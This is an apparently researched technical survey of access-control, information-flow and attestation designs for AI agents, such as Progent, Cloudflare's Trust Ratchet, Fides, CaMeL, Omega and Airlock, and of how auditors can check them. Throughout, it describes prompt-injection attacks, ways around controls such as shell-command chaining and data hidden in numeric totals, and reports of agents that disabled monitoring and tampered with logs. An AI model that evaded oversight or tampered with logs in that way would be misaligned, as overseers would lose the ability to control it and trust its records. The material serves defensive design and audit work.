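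These tests are small and tightly controlled, and the designs of the two systems almost guarantee the outcome. The tests show that PORTICO's withdrawal mechanism works as intended, but they don't measure how often an agent would misuse an old permission in practice.

Withdrawing permissions can also stop agents from finishing their tasks. Over 185 runs of controlled coding tasks, agents completed 87% under PORTICO and 97% under an ordinary fixed list of permissions. In a supplementary test on real software projects, they succeeded in 31 of 42 cases with PORTICO and in all 42 when permissions lasted for the whole task. Some contracts ended a permission too early and gave the agent no way to get it back.

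### What an auditor can prove

An auditor can learn more from a declared Progent policy than from most other limits, because a solver can prove a property of every possible call. Suppose an operator claims that its agents can publish only alpha. The auditor can use the solver to search for a call to `publish` that the policy allows and whose library is not "alpha". If the solver proves that no such call exists, the policy blocks every attempt to publish another library. An auditor who instead tests whether a model follows an instruction can't prove this, however many tests the model passes.

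Monotonic confinement reduces the number of proofs the auditor needs. If the initial policy has the property, so does every policy produced by narrowing it. The auditor therefore needs to check only the initial policy for each task and the policy after each approved expansion. If a system made 10,000 updates in a month and 6% were expansions, the auditor would need 600 checks plus one per task, which a program could run. If the property is a forbid rule in a fixed generic policy, one check is enough for all tasks.

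To test whether the limit blocks calls, the auditor can send prewritten ones directly to the part of the harness that applies the rules. The auditor should also submit a policy update that adds a permission and confirm that it waits for approval. Solvers sometimes fail to reach an answer on difficult formulas, particularly ones with complicated text patterns, so the auditor should check that the harness treats the update as an expansion when this happens.

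The approval setting matters as much as the rules. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes another access-control system for agents, which has a mode called YOLO. When the system denies a call in that mode, a language model identifies the missing permission and grants it, and the agent tries again. Sharma and Grossman warn that YOLO provides no security beyond a log of the permissions it added.

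AC4A also shows how much these systems depend on accurate descriptions of tools. It organizes resources in a hierarchy, so permission to read a calendar for 2026 includes permission to read October 2026. Each application supplies a function that reports which resources a call will use. If a calendar's function reports that a call reads only January, but the call reads up to the middle of February, AC4A will let an agent with permission for January read the February entries too. Sharma and Grossman acknowledge that AC4A can't detect the error. Progent has the same weakness, because its solver analyzes a tool's name and arguments, not the code that runs.

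The auditor therefore has to examine the tools as well as the policy. If `publish` also updates a second library, the proof about alpha is still mathematically correct but no longer describes what happens. The auditor also has to look for tools that bypass the check. Progent can run as a proxy between an agent and its outside tools without changes to the agent, but the proxy can't check calls to tools built into the agent. Developers can cover those by adding Progent to the agent's code.

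A general shell tool is the hardest case because its one argument is a line of text that can start any program on the machine. A rule that allows any command beginning with `pytest`, a program that runs tests, also allows `pytest tests; npm publish`, which runs the tests and then publishes a package. The solver can prove that every permitted command begins with `pytest`, but that doesn't limit what else the command runs. Allowing only the exact command `npm test` doesn't solve the problem either, because that command runs whatever script the project's files specify, and a coding agent can edit those files.

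PORTICO tries to work out which files, network addresses and packages a shell command will affect. It denies any command it can't classify, or requires explicit approval. Santos-Grueiro checked this method only on the commands that appeared in the tests.

A developer could replace the shell with narrow tools such as `run_tests` and `publish`. That would work for the release agent, but most coding agents need to run many different programs. For them, it is better to run the shell inside an operating-system sandbox that contains no publishing token. The auditor can then check the rules for other tools with a solver and the sandbox with denial tests. But checking each call separately won't catch a series of permitted calls that together do harm.

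To find out whether the limit held throughout the period, an auditor needs every version of the policy, every approval, and every call with its arguments. AC4A logs when someone creates, removes or uses a permission, and PORTICO records each grant, denial and withdrawal with a reason. Because the checks are deterministic, the auditor can rerun them on the records and look for decisions that don't match. The approvals need a separate check, because if someone approved 500 expansions in a month, each within two seconds, the system followed its rules but nobody was reviewing the requests. Rerunning the checks also can't reveal a missing entry, so an operator who controls the log could hide a forbidden call by deleting its record.

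## Permissions that shrink as a task proceeds: Cloudflare's Agent Access Model

The composition problem is that a sequence of tool calls can do harm even when each call is harmless on its own and follows the rules. Suppose the library's repository contains a private report of an unfixed security flaw. The coding agent reads the report, and the research agent then opens a web page. Their permissions allow both calls, but the page's address contains the report's text, which the site's owner can read in the server's records. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) point out in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* that even a web search can have effects outsiders can observe.

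A fixed list of allowed calls can't solve this problem, because it allows those calls in any order. The maintainer wants the agents to be able to browse the web and then read the report, so both calls have to be on the list. But then the agents can also read the report first and browse the web afterwards.

Reviewing the agents one at a time also misses the problem. The coding agent can read private files and the research agent can send text out, but neither can do both. The orchestrator passes messages between them, so private text can still get out. Even a rule that considered each agent's own history would fail, because the research agent never opened the report. The check needs a record of what all the agents in the task have read.

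### A ceiling, a credential and two checkpoints

In August 2026 Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, proposed a design that keeps such a record. Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, treats all the work in a task as a unit with a single set of permissions. Before the task starts, the system fixes a ceiling, which is the most that any agent in the task may do. A person or an authorized system writes a template once for each kind of task, and each run then gets

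ceiling = template ∩ permissions of whoever starts the task ∩ permissions of the agent service ∩ rules set by the data's owners.

While a task is running, an agent can't raise the ceiling by asking and a person can't raise it either, so anything beyond it requires a new task. Progent is more flexible because it lets a person approve an expansion partway through.

The credential for the task expires no later than the task does. Existing standards for token exchange and proof of possession can supply it. The harness holds the key, and the model never receives it. Because the proof doesn't cover a call's arguments, the harness has to finalize the complete request, including the arguments and the recipient, before checking it, and then carry out exactly that request.

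The system checks actions in two places. The harness checks tool calls, and can inspect their arguments and tell a read from a deletion. The network checks outgoing connections, including those from programs started by a tool call, though often with little more information than the destination. If a bug lets a request past the harness, the network's rules still apply. But both checks depend on the same store of policies and task state, so an error there could defeat both. Silverlock requires this store to fail closed.

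### The Trust Ratchet

The Trust Ratchet is the part of the design that deals with composition. The operator lists protected events in advance, such as reading a customer table, and the permissions that each one removes. When a protected event occurs, every agent in the task loses those permissions until the task ends. In the library update, reading the security report could remove web access from all the agents, so the research agent could browse only until someone opened the report.

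Several agents may be working in parallel on different machines, which take time to learn about a change. The harness therefore holds the protected data back while the system makes the change:

1. The harness receives the data and keeps it out of the model's context.
2. The shared store records a new version of the task's permissions. It processes one update at a time, so two changes can't overwrite each other.
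3. Each enforcement point stops using the old version, clears any decisions it has saved, and confirms the new version. Harnesses cancel old work or let it finish, and the network closes or rechecks open connections.
4. When every enforcement point has confirmed, the harness releases the data to the model.

If the harness released the data first, an agent could send it out through a checkpoint that was still applying the old rules. Holding the data back until step 4 means that earlier requests can't contain it and any later request meets the new rules. Open connections need separate treatment because the network may have approved them under the old rules, and an agent could use them to send the data later.

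If any enforcement point's confirmation is missing, the data stays blocked, so the task depends on all of them working. With ten enforcement points that each independently fail to confirm one in 1,000 changes, about 1% of changes would block the task.

The ratchet still applies when protected data moves to a new task. The data can enter only as an input classified at least as strictly as its source, and the new task starts with the restrictions in place. An authorized process can lower the classification, so that process needs careful control too.

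### The ledger reconciliation

Silverlock's example is an agent that checks a finance team's accounts every night. It collects a report from a payment processor, compares the report with two ledgers, and posts a short summary to the finance team's channel. It can also open a support case with the processor to deal with certain exceptions. The ratchet has two states:

| Operation | Baseline | Restricted |
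|---|---|---|
| Collect the processor's report | allowed | blocked |
| Open a support case | allowed | blocked |
| Read the two ledgers | allowed | allowed |
| Post a summary to the finance channel | allowed | allowed |

A run proceeds as follows:

1. The scheduler starts the task. The system sets a ceiling that lasts ten minutes and issues the credential.
2. The agent requests the processor's report. The operator has classified the report as protected, so the harness holds it and starts the change to the restricted state.
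3. The enforcement points confirm the change, and the harness gives the agent the report.
4. The agent reads the ledgers. An attacker has planted an instruction in one of the memos, telling the agent to attach the full account history to a support case.
5. The agent tries to open the case. The harness refuses, because the restricted state doesn't include that operation.
6. The agent tries to connect directly to the same destination. The network refuses independently, and the log records both refusals.

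A fixed rule would have let the agent open the support case, because the original ceiling included that operation. The ratchet blocks it without any need to detect that the memo is an attack.

Data could still leave through the summary, so the design restricts its form. The summary contains a status and numerical totals, with a size limit and no free text. Trusted software validates and stores the summary, then gives the agent an identifier for it. The posting tool accepts only that identifier and always posts to the finance channel.

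The example also shows how a ratchet can block legitimate work. An agent would find many exceptions by comparing the report with the ledgers, but by then it could no longer open a support case. It could still report a failed download, since that happens before the protected data arrives. To report a discrepancy in the accounts, someone would have to start another task, which would also start out restricted if it needed the protected figures.

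### Labels on data: Microsoft's Fides

The ratchet restricts a whole task after a single read of protected data. Information-flow control, which dates from the 1970s, instead labels each piece of data and checks where it may go. A confidentiality label lists who may read the data, and an integrity label records whether it comes from a trusted source.

When a program combines data, the result gets the stricter label. If Alice, Ben and Carol may read one document, and Ben, Carol and Dan may read another, only Ben and Carol may read a summary of both. The summary is untrusted if either document is. If *S* is the set of people who may read some data and *R* is the set who would receive a message containing it, the system allows the message only if

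*R* ⊆ *S*.

Language models make labels harder to track because nobody can reliably tell which parts of a prompt influenced an answer. The safe approach is to give the answer the strictest combination of all the labels in the prompt. But then one untrusted email makes everything the agent does afterwards untrusted, which resembles the ratchet's effect on a task.

Fides, which Costa and colleagues at Microsoft presented in May 2025, avoids much of this by hiding data from the model that plans the task. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize three emails and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. Fides works like this:

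1. The planning model calls the email tool. Fides stores the untrusted text in a variable, and the model sees only the variable's name.
2. The planning model asks a second model, which has no tools, to summarize the contents of the variable. The summary goes into another variable, also labeled untrusted.
3. The planning model asks to send the second variable to the colleague. Fides checks the labels, fills in the text and sends it.

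An instruction planted in an email can distort the summary but can't change the recipient, because the planning model never receives the email. If the next step depends on an email's contents, the planning model can get a restricted answer from the second model, such as yes or no. A policy may allow the system to act on a yes-or-no answer because it carries only one bit of untrusted information.

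In the case of the poisoned release, Fides could restrict the second model's answer to components the library already uses, such as "parser" or "logger", so the attacker's page couldn't introduce a new package name. The page could still cause an unnecessary upgrade of one of those components.

Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo, the benchmark also used for Progent, with agents running on GPT-4o. The completion figures below are averages over its four simulated environments, measured without attacks:

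| | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no label checks | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary agent, label checks | 0 | 42% |
| Fides, no label checks | 21 | 61% |
| Fides, label checks | 0 | 50% |

The checks stopped every attack, and hiding data in variables recovered some of the lost usefulness. With GPT-4o, usefulness fell from 84% to 50%, a large loss, though Costa and colleagues call the overall loss modest. Better models can use the variables more effectively. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, Fides's lead over an ordinary agent with the same kind of checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Other failures result from the policy. Many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the checks are meant to prevent.

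The count of zero successful attacks against Fides with checks leaves out three that AgentDojo scored as successful, which the researchers excluded after inspecting them by hand. Across the systems tested, some of the attacks AgentDojo counted were actions the policy permits, such as harmless Slack messages. The researchers also labeled a data field untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. Real operators don't know in advance which fields attackers will use, so their labels will be less accurate.

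Fides also doesn't stop leaks through an agent's choices. If an agent contacts one website when a company is profitable and another when it isn't, an observer learns something about the company's finances even though neither message contains private data.

### Planning before reading: Google DeepMind's CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind also presented in 2025, makes the plan before any model reads untrusted data. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. One model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. When the program needs facts from documents, a second model, which has no tools, extracts them. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a policy that can use these records.

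For example, a program might read a channel's messages, extract Bob's email address and send him the time of a meeting. An attacker who posts in the channel can't add a step to the program, but might get the second model to extract the wrong address. CaMeL's policy can block the message because the address came from an untrusted source. The policy would then block the message even if the address were correct, unless it accepts another source for the address.

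This separation guarantees that planted text can't rewrite the program, whichever model reads the text. The guarantee doesn't cover the values the program uses, so protecting those depends on the policies and labels.

CaMeL can catch the leaked security report by tracking its text from the repository to the web request. It is less suited to rules about what must happen over a whole task, because it checks policies one call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues address this with CaMeLoT, an extension published in September 2026. Before any tool runs, CaMeLoT translates the program into a diagram of all the paths it could take, and a model checker searches those paths for a violation. In the notation of the temporal logic it uses, the rule that no release may come before the tests would be

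**A**[¬publish **U** run_tests].

**A** means "on all paths" and **U** means "until", so on every path the program must not call `publish` until it has called `run_tests`. If the checker finds a path that breaks the rule, CaMeLoT sends that path back to the planning model, which can try to repair the program. The check can prove that the program calls the tests first, but not that the tests will pass. CaMeLoT also simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe programs.

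### Evidence for the Agent Access Model

Cloudflare's proposal has much less evidence behind it than Fides. Silverlock reports no measurements of attacks stopped, tasks completed or delays added, and presents the model as a reference architecture, not a detailed specification. Cloudflare also has a commercial interest in the proposal, because it sells the kind of programmable network and computing platform that Silverlock suggests could host these controls.

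If every route passes a checkpoint and the operator has classified the data correctly, the ratchet still prevents an agent from using a removed permission after reading protected data, whatever instructions it has received. It is harder to judge how much useful work the agent could do under it. The closest measurement comes from Costa and colleagues' test, in which the ordinary agent completed half as many tasks once label checks applied. The comparison is rough, because much of that loss came from restrictions on untrusted data, while the ratchet is mainly meant to protect confidential data. The ratchet might cause a smaller loss if its policy is narrow, or a larger one if it is broad.

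Silverlock proposes fixing bad policies by reviewing the logs and adjusting the template for future tasks. A permission that goes unused over many successful runs might be unnecessary, and repeated refusals might show that a template is too strict. A person has to decide, because an attacker could repeat a forbidden request until it looked routine, and an unused permission might be needed in a rare emergency.

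Approved outputs can also leak data. In the ledger example, a compromised agent could hide a 16-digit card number in two eight-digit totals. The format would be correct, so only checking the totals themselves would reveal the problem. The card number would still reach only the finance channel, so the attacker would need access to that channel or to something that copies its messages.

No outside organization appears to have published a reply to the proposal or an implementation of it by early October 2026. Cloudflare's *WriteGuard* describes related controls on individual tools, which the company built for its own MCP servers and offers customers in a private beta. These controls are more like the harness's check on each call than like the ratchet. Cloudflare has also announced Cloudflare OS, a platform that gives each person an agent and a workspace. It appears to be closer to the ratchet,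 because it logs what an agent has read and can use the log to block later actions.

### Agents that serve several people

The Agent Access Model assumes that each task has one fixed set of permissions, but companies also want agents that work for a whole team. Suppose Alice is allowed to see revenue figures and Bob isn't. An agent in their shared channel uses a document that only Alice can open to summarize a discussion, and then Bob asks it a question. If the agent draws on the summary, it may reveal the figures to Bob. Silverlock calls this the multiplayer access control problem and doesn't claim to solve it.

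Under Cloudflare's rule for its own staff, an agent shared with a colleague should give that colleague only the access they already have. If Alice shares her agent with Bob, this rule determines which documents the agent may open for him, but not what it may tell him from its memory of working for Alice. Saved answers create the same problem, because an answer prepared for Alice may contain information Bob isn't allowed to see.

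One safe option is to limit the agent to documents that everyone in the group may read, but this quickly becomes restrictive. If each of ten people can read 80% of a company's documents, and their permissions are independent, only about 11% of the documents are open to all ten. Permissions on real teams overlap more than this, but a single new member with few permissions can still make the agent much less useful. Another option is to give each person a separate agent, which loses the shared context that made a team agent attractive.

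Silverlock suggests labeling everything in the agent's context and checking the labels against the requester's rights, both before data enters the context and before an answer leaves it. Fides's lists of permitted readers provide a rule for this check. However, an answer gets the combined restrictions of everything the model read to produce it, so an agent with a long shared memory might soon have little it could tell anyone. Keeping data in variables would help, but someone would have to maintain the labels through search, text generation and storage. Silverlock knows of no widely used system that does all of this.

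Silverlock cites CI-Work, a benchmark of simulated office tasks in which this problem already occurs, with privacy violation rates of 15.8% to 50.9%.

### Testing the ratchet

Under the Agent Access Model, an auditor can read the task's template, which declares the limit, and the ratchet's policy, which lists the permissions that each protected event removes. The auditor can often test every case. If there are *k* protected events and each always removes the same permissions, the task's state depends only on which events have occurred, so there are at most 2^*k* states. With three events and 20 operations, there are at most 8 × 20 = 160 combinations of state and operation to test.

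To test whether the limit is enforced, the auditor can put a dummy record in a protected table, have the harness read it, and then send prewritten requests for the operations that should now be blocked. The auditor should also try a direct connection from a separate program, because a refusal by the harness doesn't show whether the network would block the connection too. Both refusals should appear in the log, and an operation that the policy still allows should succeed. If the auditor disconnects one enforcement point before the read, the harness should withhold the record. Renewing the credential after the read should not restore the lost permissions.

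These tests apply only within the mediation boundary. A remote tool server has its own connections, so it could receive data through an approved call and forward it without the harness or the operator's network detecting it. The ratchet also depends on correct labels, as do Fides and CaMeL. If someone has copied a protected ledger into an ordinary spreadsheet, reading the spreadsheet won't trigger the ratchet. The auditor therefore needs an inventory of where protected data is stored as well as a list of the routes by which it can leave.

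An auditor can check a whole period with the activity log, which records each operation, its result and the version of the task's permissions in force. A program can search the log for any task that regained a permission, or used one after the event that should have removed it. The log should also show that every enforcement point confirmed a permission change before the harness released the data. Encrypted traffic and failures in the recording system can leave gaps, which Silverlock wants operators to disclose. The log is meant to be append-only, but Silverlock leaves any protection against tampering to the storage system.

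## Attested runtimes and tamper-evident logs: the Omega system

An auditor checking whether Progent's rules or Cloudflare's ratchet were enforced last month has to rely on the operator's configuration files and logs. A configuration file shows which limits the operator intended, but not whether the machine applied them. The operator can edit the logs, and agents may be able to as well. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi et al., 2026) reports that audits following recent sandbox escapes found agents that had disabled monitoring and tampered with logs.

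Remote attestation gives an auditor evidence of which code a distant machine loaded, and a tamper-evident log lets others detect changes to old entries. Omega, a research system from December 2025, combines the two in a harness for chained agents.

### How remote attestation works

Some processors and cloud services offer a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that the rest of the machine can't read or change. The hardware can also sign a statement about the code running there. Suppose an auditor wants to confirm that a distant machine is running a particular harness whose source code is public:

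1. When the machine loads the harness, the hardware computes a hash of the code, called the measurement. A hash is a short fingerprint. Changing one character of the code changes it, and nobody can feasibly find different code with the same hash.
2. The auditor sends the machine a random number, called a nonce.
3. The hardware puts the measurement and the nonce in a report and signs it with a key that the operator can't extract. A certificate from the chip maker or cloud provider vouches for the key.
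4. The auditor checks the signature, the certificate and the nonce, then compares the measurement with a published value or computes it from the source code.

Without the nonce, the operator could load the right code once, save the report, and keep presenting it after switching to other code.

A program can also ask the hardware to sign extra data, such as a hash of a request and its answer. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) used this on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves to show that an agent's answer had passed through a particular guardrail, a filter that checks requests and answers. In ten trials, they altered a line of the guardrail's code, and each time the measurement did not match the expected value. Producing a report took about 0.1 seconds, but running inside the enclave slowed the agent's responses by 25% to 38%.

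One of the guardrails caught only 54% of the unsafe content in a test set. An answer it wrongly passed would still come with a valid proof that the guardrail had run. The language model ran outside the enclave, behind another company's API, so the attestation covered the code that sent requests to the model but not the model itself.

### Confidential virtual machines

A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, and a cloud company can run many on one physical machine. The hypervisor, the program that manages them, can normally read their memory. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts the memory and prevents the hypervisor from reading or altering it. AMD, Intel and Arm have each designed a version. A confidential virtual machine can hold a complete operating system with agents and their tools, and the hardware measures its initial contents.

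A confidential virtual machine protects its contents from the outside but doesn't protect the programs inside it from each other. If an agent shares the machine with its harness and takes control of the operating system, the agent can rewrite the harness's rules. A new attestation report could still contain the correct measurement, because the hardware took that measurement at startup. Abdollahi and colleagues warn that attestation does not prove that measured software remains uncompromised. *Full Trust Alchemist* (2025) describes a prototype that reduces this gap by extending attestation to events and settings after startup.

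### Hash chains and Merkle trees

The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain, in which each hash covers both an entry and the previous hash:

*hᵢ* = *H*(*hᵢ*₋₁, entry *i*).

If someone changes entry 3, *h*₃ and every later hash change too. Anyone who kept a copy of the latest hash can detect the change by recomputing the chain. But to check one old entry, they need all the entries after it, which may number in the millions and contain private data.

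A Merkle tree avoids this problem. Suppose the harness for the library update has logged eight tool calls, and entry 5 records the release of version 2.4.1 of alpha. The harness hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash, called the root, remains:

```
                       root
                /                \
         h1234                      h5678
        /     \                    /     \
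     h12       h34              h56       h78
    /   \     /   \            /   \     /   \
  h1    h2   h3    h4        h5    h6   h7    h8
```

Here `h56` is the hash of `h5` and `h6` together. To prove that the log contains entry 5, the operator gives the auditor the entry and three sibling hashes: `h6`, `h78` and `h1234`. The auditor then works up the tree:

1. Hash entry 5 to get `h5`.
2. Hash `h5` with `h6` to get `h56`.
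3. Hash `h56` with `h78` to get `h5678`.
4. Hash `h1234` with `h5678` to get the root.

If the result matches a root that the auditor already trusts, the log contains entry 5 exactly as shown. The auditor never sees the other seven entries. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log of a million entries needs only 20 hashes.

An auditor can also use the tree to check that nobody changed earlier entries as the log grew. When the log had four entries, its root was `h1234`. An auditor who kept that root needs only `h5678` to compute the new root and confirm that the first four entries haven't changed.

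All of this depends on where the auditor got the root. An operator that wanted to hide a release could replace entry 5, recompute `h5`, `h56`, `h5678` and the root in a fraction of a second, and present a log with no internal errors. Signing the root wouldn't help if the operator holds the signing key. Only someone with a copy of the old root could detect the change, so the operator has to give each new root to an outsider. If it does this once a day, it can rewrite at most the last day's entries undetected.

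*Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a system in which a separate program signs a record of every command an agent runs through it and counts any it failed to record. The agent can't reach that program, so it can't alter the record. But the program runs on the same host as the rest of the system, so whoever controls the host could interfere with it.

Abdollahi and colleagues, several of whom work at Microsoft, built Airlock to send its records to an append-only ledger that Microsoft runs. It sends the records themselves as well as hashes, because a root hash can reveal that someone deleted an entry but can't restore it. Airlock doesn't let an agent open a new encrypted web connection until the ledger has stored a record of it. This adds about 0.26 seconds per connection and 3.8 seconds to an average task. File accesses don't wait for the ledger, so an attacker who took over the logging software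 could erase the last few seconds of file-access records.

Even then, the log covers only actions within the mediation boundary, and the auditor needs evidence that the logger was running there.

### Inside Omega

Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, designed Omega to run agents, check their calls and record them inside one attested machine. A separate confidential virtual machine for each agent would be slow and wasteful, since each took about 18 seconds to start and a server can hold only about 500. Omega puts many agents in one, and uses an AMD feature that divides it into privilege levels:

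| Level | What runs there | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (highest) | trusted monitor | measures software as it loads and controls what the other levels can access |
| 1 | harness, with the policy engine and logger | starts agents, checks their calls and keeps the log |
| 2 | agents and the language model | carry out the task |

The main part of the harness, which Bodea and colleagues call the "agent orchestrator", is ordinary software rather than an agent that divides up tasks. Each agent has its own memory and must go through the harness to reach the network or storage. The language model runs on an NVIDIA graphics processor that has its own attestation and encrypts its traffic to and from the main processor.

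Attestation begins with the main processor, which measures the trusted monitor before the virtual machine starts. The monitor then measures the rest of Omega as it loads, and Omega checks the graphics processor's report. A user who sends a nonce receives all this evidence and a public key whose hash is in the signed report. The user and Omega use that key to set up encryption, which ensures that the user's requests go to the machine that produced the report.

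Each finished task comes with a smaller report covering the agents' code, the model, the policies, the user's input and the result. Measuring all of these takes about 26 seconds the first time, but Omega can reuse most of the measurements for later tasks. Measuring the input and result takes 0.2 seconds. Because the report identifies the model by its hash, an auditor can confirm that two tasks used the same model without seeing its weights.

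When an agent calls a tool or another agent, the harness extracts the destination, function name and arguments from the message. It checks them against a policy, much as Progent does, then forwards the call or returns an error. A policy can also cap the number of calls to a function or require the user's approval. For the library update, it could let the release agent call `publish` only on the registry's tool server, only for alpha, and only once. An auditor should check whether such a cap applies to each agent separately or to the whole chain.

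Messages between agents go through the same check, so a policy can stop the research agent from contacting the release agent. But like Progent's rules, the policies don't track where a message's content came from, so the false claim about the helper package could still reach the coding agent.

The log records when agents start and stop, which tasks they receive, their calls to the model, to tools and to each other, and every policy decision. Omega encrypts the entries before storing them. It also numbers them with a trusted counter, so that nobody can secretly replace the log with an older copy. Users receive the relevant entries along with each result, so someone other than the operator has a copy of them. But when a company runs agents for itself, it is both operator and user, so no outsider has a copy unless the company provides one.

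### What the researchers measured

Bodea and colleagues tested the policies with attacks adapted from the MCPSecBench benchmark. They planted malicious instructions in the agent's context and gave it simulated tools. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The five kinds of attack included sending out private data, repeating a purchase and changing the amount of a payment. Each kind succeeded at least 90% of the time without the policies and never succeeded with them.

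The researchers wrote these policies for attacks they already knew about, so the result shows that the engine enforces a suitable policy, but not that operators will write one. To stop changes to payments, the policy also required the user to confirm each transfer, and the researchers assumed the user would reject the altered ones.

The agent made the correct tool call in 99% of cases without an attack, 71% under attack, and 81% under attack with the policies on. So attackers could still disrupt a task when they couldn't cause the harm they wanted. Bodea and colleagues don't report the rate with the policies on and no attack, which would show how often the policies interfere with ordinary work.

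Checking a call took about 40 milliseconds, compared with 1.67 seconds for a typical query to the model. Omega started an agent in about a tenth of a second, and each step of a task took 5% to 20% less time than with a separate confidential virtual machine for each agent. By Bodea and colleagues' own figures, Omega was 7% slower per step than ordinary virtual machines and 36% slower than containers, a lighter form of isolation, although they claim that it matches the performance of ordinary deployments.

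A more serious limitation is that the prototype lacked the privilege levels, and the researchers also tested it without the layered measurement at startup. They estimated that switching between levels would add less than 0.1% to the running time. The tests support the claims about the policy engine and performance, but they provide no evidence that the levels would serve their main purpose, which is to keep an agent that controls its own level from reaching the policy or the log.

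Bodea and colleagues also used Tamarin, a tool for analyzing security protocols, to prove that if a report is valid, a genuine Omega system computed the result. The proof covers a mathematical model of the attestation protocol, not Omega's code, and assumes that the hardware's own attestation works.

Airlock separates the agent from its harness more strictly by giving each its own confidential virtual machine. The agent's machine can reach files and the network only through the harness's machine, even if the agent controls its own operating system. The agent also receives fake credentials, which the harness replaces with real ones in approved requests. In the library update, an agent that found the file with the publishing token would get only a fake token.

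Abdollahi and colleagues built a working version of Airlock, but no commercially available processor had the Arm features it needs. So they checked its functions on an emulator and measured its speed on a development board that imitates those features in software. Tasks took 7% longer than with one confidential virtual machine, and the outside ledger added another 4%. These tests don't show how well the real hardware would keep the two machines apart.

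### Evidence for each action

Attesting the machine is one way to make agents' actions checkable. Another is to require each important action to come with its own evidence. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, calls his version of this institutional attestation, after the way a pharmacy requires a valid prescription without asking how the doctor reached the diagnosis. The agent can plan freely but can't carry out designated high-risk actions itself. To publish alpha under this system:

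1. The release agent declares that it wants to publish, and a central service called the hub gives it a random identifier for that request.
2. The agent asks independent services to confirm that the tests passed, that two people approved the code, and that a security scan found no serious flaws. Each service signs its answer together with the identifier and an expiry time.
3. The hub checks the signatures, the identifier and the expiry times, then applies a fixed rule to the answers.
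4. If the rule is satisfied, the hub publishes the library or gives the agent a narrow permission to do so. It records the decision and the evidence in a tamper-evident log.

Unlike an OAuth scope, this system can make a release depend on the tests passing. The agent can't forge the services' answers because it has no access to their keys. The system would block the poisoned release if the scan or the reviewers recognized the helper package as malicious. The hub only checks who signed an answer, so it would accept a false one from a compromised service.

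Salfeld-Nebgen has published proof-of-concept code but no measurements. In his software deployment example, the test service's signed answer contains the test result but doesn't identify the version of the code. Unless the hub ties each request to one version, an agent could have the service test a clean version and then publish a different one.

Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, check a whole task instead of a single action. A contract states what the agent may do, and a gateway signs a decision on each request. A recorder signs each event and links it to the one before. Afterwards, a program checks that:

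- the task began under a valid contract;
- every action with an outside effect had the gateway's permission;
- no recorded effect followed a refusal;
- the signatures and hash links are intact;
- the recorded settings and inputs match those saved for a replay.

If all five hold, the system issues a certificate. Let *p* be the probability that an attacker gets a record through these checks even though the task broke one of the guarantees. Rhodes and Kang prove that

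*p* ≤ *δ* + *ε*₁ + *ε*₂ + *ε*₃.

The first term, *δ*, is the negligible chance that someone breaks the signatures or hashes. The others are the chances that an effect goes unrecorded, that the task depends on an undeclared input, and that the recorder's clock fails. If one task in 1,000 has an unrecorded effect, *ε*₁ alone is 0.1%, and stronger cryptography can't lower the bound.

To make the record complete, only one component should hold the credentials for making changes, and it should wait for the recorder's signed acknowledgment before each change.

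Rhodes and Kang's single-machine prototype added about 2.7 milliseconds per task and rejected every altered record in their tests, as its design guarantees. A valid certificate shows that the agent kept to the contract, but the contract may allow something harmful.

Replaying a task is harder when the model's answers vary. In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, Zhou (2026) tested nine models and found that some reproduced their own answers far more consistently than others. He also proves that if nobody can verify the behavior of one agent in the middle of a chain, nobody can fully verify the agents that depend on its output. Attested hardware also doesn't detect when an agent acquires a new tool while its attested code stays the same. Zhou built a system in which the agent's certificate contains a hash of its tools and becomes invalid if they change. He tested it on chains of 5 to 20 agents.

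A zero-knowledge proof can show that a program produced a given result without revealing the program's private inputs. The verifier relies on mathematics and does not need to trust the hardware. Checking a proof is fast, and a version of Zhou's system that uses these proofs verifies an agent in 13.8 milliseconds. Creating a proof takes much more computation, and Jin and colleagues chose trusted hardware partly because they consider zero-knowledge proofs too computationally demanding. The proof also covers only the computation, so it could show that a policy engine evaluated a rule correctly, but not that the harness enforced the result.

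Auditors should check what a vendor means by "attestation", because the word sometimes refers to weaker evidence. Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, compare an agent's model, tools and prompt with approved versions. They tested this only in a simulation, where the comparison ran in the same process as the agents and produced no signed report. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, built a system for scientific computing clusters that signs records of agents' system calls and checks them about once a second. It detects violations after they begin and then tries to contain them.

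### What attestation adds to an audit

To check the declared limit, an auditor can ask the operator for the policy's text, hash it, and compare the hash with the one in the attestation report. A match ties the policy to a particular task, which a settings page can't do. But attestation can't show that the policy was adequate. If someone misspelled `publish` in a rule meant to cap releases, the hashes would still match even though the rule had no effect.

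The auditor still has to send prewritten calls to see whether the limit blocks them. With attestation, the results should apply to every run with the same code and policy. In GitLab's denial test, a project could substitute another program that printed the expected output. Attestation addresses this weakness because a different program would have a different measurement.

Attestation doesn't cover actions outside the attested machine. The operator could run a second, unattested copy of the release agent with the same publishing token, and Omega's records would not show it. The registry could block that copy's releases by accepting releases only from a machine that proves it is running an approved harness and policy. Abdollahi and colleagues suggest a similar check for a website that takes bookings from agents.

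To check a whole period, the auditor needs an attestation report for every task or restart, and log roots that an outsider received at the time. Airlock connects the two by putting the report at the start of the log and identifying the current startup in every entry the ledger stores. The auditor can then detect changes to stored records and confirm which software wrote them. If the harness was compromised after startup, its later entries are unreliable even though the measurement is still correct.

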